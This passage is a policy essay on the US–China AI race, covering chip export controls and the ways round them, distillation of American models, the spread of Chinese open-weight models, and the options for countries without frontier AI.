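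The change bears on the distinction between absolute and relative gains. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can let its rival improve as long as it improves too, whereas one that wants the largest possible lead gains whenever its rival slows down. The 2022 controls cost American companies sales, as the Cold War controls did, and came before the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT, so they are fairly good evidence that the government would give up income to improve its relative position. But Sullivan's stated reason was national security, so the controls fit Powell's account of relative gains at least as well as they fit a wish to be first.

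Today's chip shortage makes the effect of export controls harder to interpret. Nvidia's H200 is several times as powerful as the chips that earlier rules allowed it to sell to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, argues that America loses more compute than China gains from each H200 exported there, because the factories that make H200s could make newer and better chips for American customers.

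Suppose some factory capacity can make either 100 units of compute for China or 150 for American buyers. Exporting would leave America with 150 fewer units, so a government that cared only about its own compute (Grieco's k at zero) would refuse. If the factories had spare capacity, exporting would bring in money without reducing America's compute, and a refusal would then show concern about China's gains. An outside observer of two AI agents would therefore need to know whether their supply chains had spare capacity before concluding anything from an embargo.

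American policy has changed direction several times. In 2025 the Trump administration tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in December it decided to allow sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia was preparing to export it in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. On 16 November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Like the officials who argued about Japan in the 1980s, American officials have not settled how much a rival's gains should count.

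Chinese companies have found ways round the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, and Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. Companies can also rent restricted chips, because the controls cover sales but not remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their main models on such chips in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

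In October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Countries that trail in a technology usually have little to gain from blocking its spread, so the draft suggests that China sees itself as a leader in at least some of these fields.

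### What a lead is supposed to be for

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues unusually openly that America and its allies should seek a lead over China in the best AI models. It says they could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by enforcing chip controls and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, American models are one to two years ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains influence by selling cheap, good-enough AI around the world.

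Most of the paper's reasons concern the use of force. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead to launch cyberattacks, gain military power and repress its own citizens. If AI agents' holdings were completely secure, the threat of attack would disappear, but an agent could still mistreat anyone living under its control.

Two other reasons for wanting a lead would still apply if rivals could not destroy each other. Anthropic expects the leader to shape the rules and norms for AI, and a rival can lose influence over these without losing any property. It also argues that a close race pushes labs to release models before testing them properly, so a comfortable lead leaves time for safety. On this argument, a large lead is useful even to a leader that has no wish to harm its rival. But a follower trying to catch up has an incentive to hurry, and might take more risks as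 the gap grows.

Anthropic thinks the lead would be self-reinforcing, as in some of Sytsma's scenarios, but does not estimate how strong this effect would be. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so the policies it recommends would help its business.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, begins with economic growth. Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world economically. The paper treats it as uncertain whether AI could cause a second divergence, but states clearly that the aim is American dominance in AI.

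It proposes to reach that aim partly by exporting American technology. Davidson argued that a country trying to outgrow the world should instead withhold its technology, because exports help everyone else grow. A government that sells AI to most countries but blocks chips for China appears to worry much more about one rival's gains than about its own share of the world economy. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also focuses on a group of countries, urging democracies to use a "narrow window to pull ahead".

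The table separates what each policy does for the country that adopts it from what it does to others.

| Policy | Effect on the country's own growth | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on chip sales to China | Costs sales, unless other buyers want the chips | Slows China |
| American promotion of AI exports | Brings in income | Takes customers from Chinese companies, but helps the buyers grow |
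| China's "AI+" programme to spread AI through its economy | Raises output | Little direct effect |
| China's draft export controls | May cost sales | Makes some Chinese technology harder to copy |
| Building data centres | Adds compute | Takes chips from others while supply is short |

Only the two sets of export controls are hard to explain without concern about a rival. Most of the money in the contest goes into data centres, which a country or company would want even without a rival.

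### How followers keep up

China trails America by much less in model performance than in compute. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with a seventh of the American total has about as much as America had two years earlier. Yet Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind, and a Stanford study reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* found that China had almost closed the performance gap.

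That study relied partly on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Futurism. The best models score around 1,500 on Arena, so the gap is about 40 points, which by the site's formula means people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The lead is small, but Arena's ordinary questions are a poor test of models that can work alone for a day, and both countries have released stronger models since.

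Followers can copy a stronger model by **distillation**, which means training their own model on its answers. In one case that Reuters found among more than 300 Chinese documents, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Developers in China can therefore use one expensive answer from an American model repeatedly.

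People who know the industry disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can't transfer everything a leading model can do, and it still takes computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

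Technology also flows from China to America. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and adapt them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led open-weight models on one widely used index on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models.

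An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. They cost little, are easy to customise and perform nearly as well as the best models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor as users. The committees call the models' spread a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and warn that removing the models later could take years and cost billions, as it did with Huawei's telephone equipment.

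Open weights also spread dangerous abilities. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model inferred the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each.

This is good evidence that followers can stay close to a leader's technology, as Davidson expected, but much weaker evidence that they can keep their share of resources. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so copying the models has not earned them enough money to match the data centres. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the side with seven times the compute can run seven times as many of them, and distillation will be less able to make up the difference.

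### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries own almost no AI infrastructure. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, fears that countries with little infrastructure will get most of the disruption from AI and few of the benefits.

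Leicht's argument depends on the gap between the leading lab and its followers compounding. A leading lab can use its best model to build the next one, spend its revenue on more compute and withhold its newest work from others. Open-weight models were then about four months behind, and Leicht expects that gap to grow because followers need access to a model to copy it. European countries might still get richer, with cheaper goods and better products. But if they had nothing the leader needed, they could hardly refuse its demands for things like land or a military base.

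This is close to marginalisation, but it rests partly on force, since a country fears demands for its land mainly because a stronger country might seize it. An indestructible agent with secure holdings could refuse such a demand, but it could still depend on the leader for AI and lose access if it refused a different demand.

The Council on Foreign Relations is more hopeful, arguing that the countries that build the best models won't necessarily gain the most from them. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are among the leaders in the share of people who use generative AI, while the United States ranks twenty-fourth. It also argues that countries that dominate one essential input could use it to bargain. Nvidia, for example, relies on China for critical minerals.

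High usage of AI can make a country richer, but this answers only half of Leicht's worry, because usage gives the country no bargaining power and a heavy user has more to lose if the supplier cuts it off. Controlling an input that AI depends on is a better defence for as long as the control lasts. Leicht also favours this, and advises countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to guard their factories and chipmaking technology from foreign buyers. But the leader in AI has a strong incentive to learn to make these inputs itself, and superhuman AI might help it do so.

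Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* suggests owning a meaningful share of the world's compute, so that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to restrict access to their models. Leicht similarly proposes that countries build data centres for American AI companies and demand equal access to their models in return. The companies would then have money at stake abroad and a reason to lobby the US government against cutting off access. A country could also seize data centres on its own territory, which gives it leverage it would not have over an agent whose holdings were secure.

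The boldest option is for allied countries to build a frontier model together. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by $100 billion for every six months of delay. That is only a little more than Anthropic has committed to spend by the end of 2030, and Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea could afford it between them. Leicht doubts that they will do it, because no finance ministry wants to borrow that much for a project with no clear customers. They would also need about 3 million advanced chips and, at first, coding tools from the United States, the country they want to depend on less.
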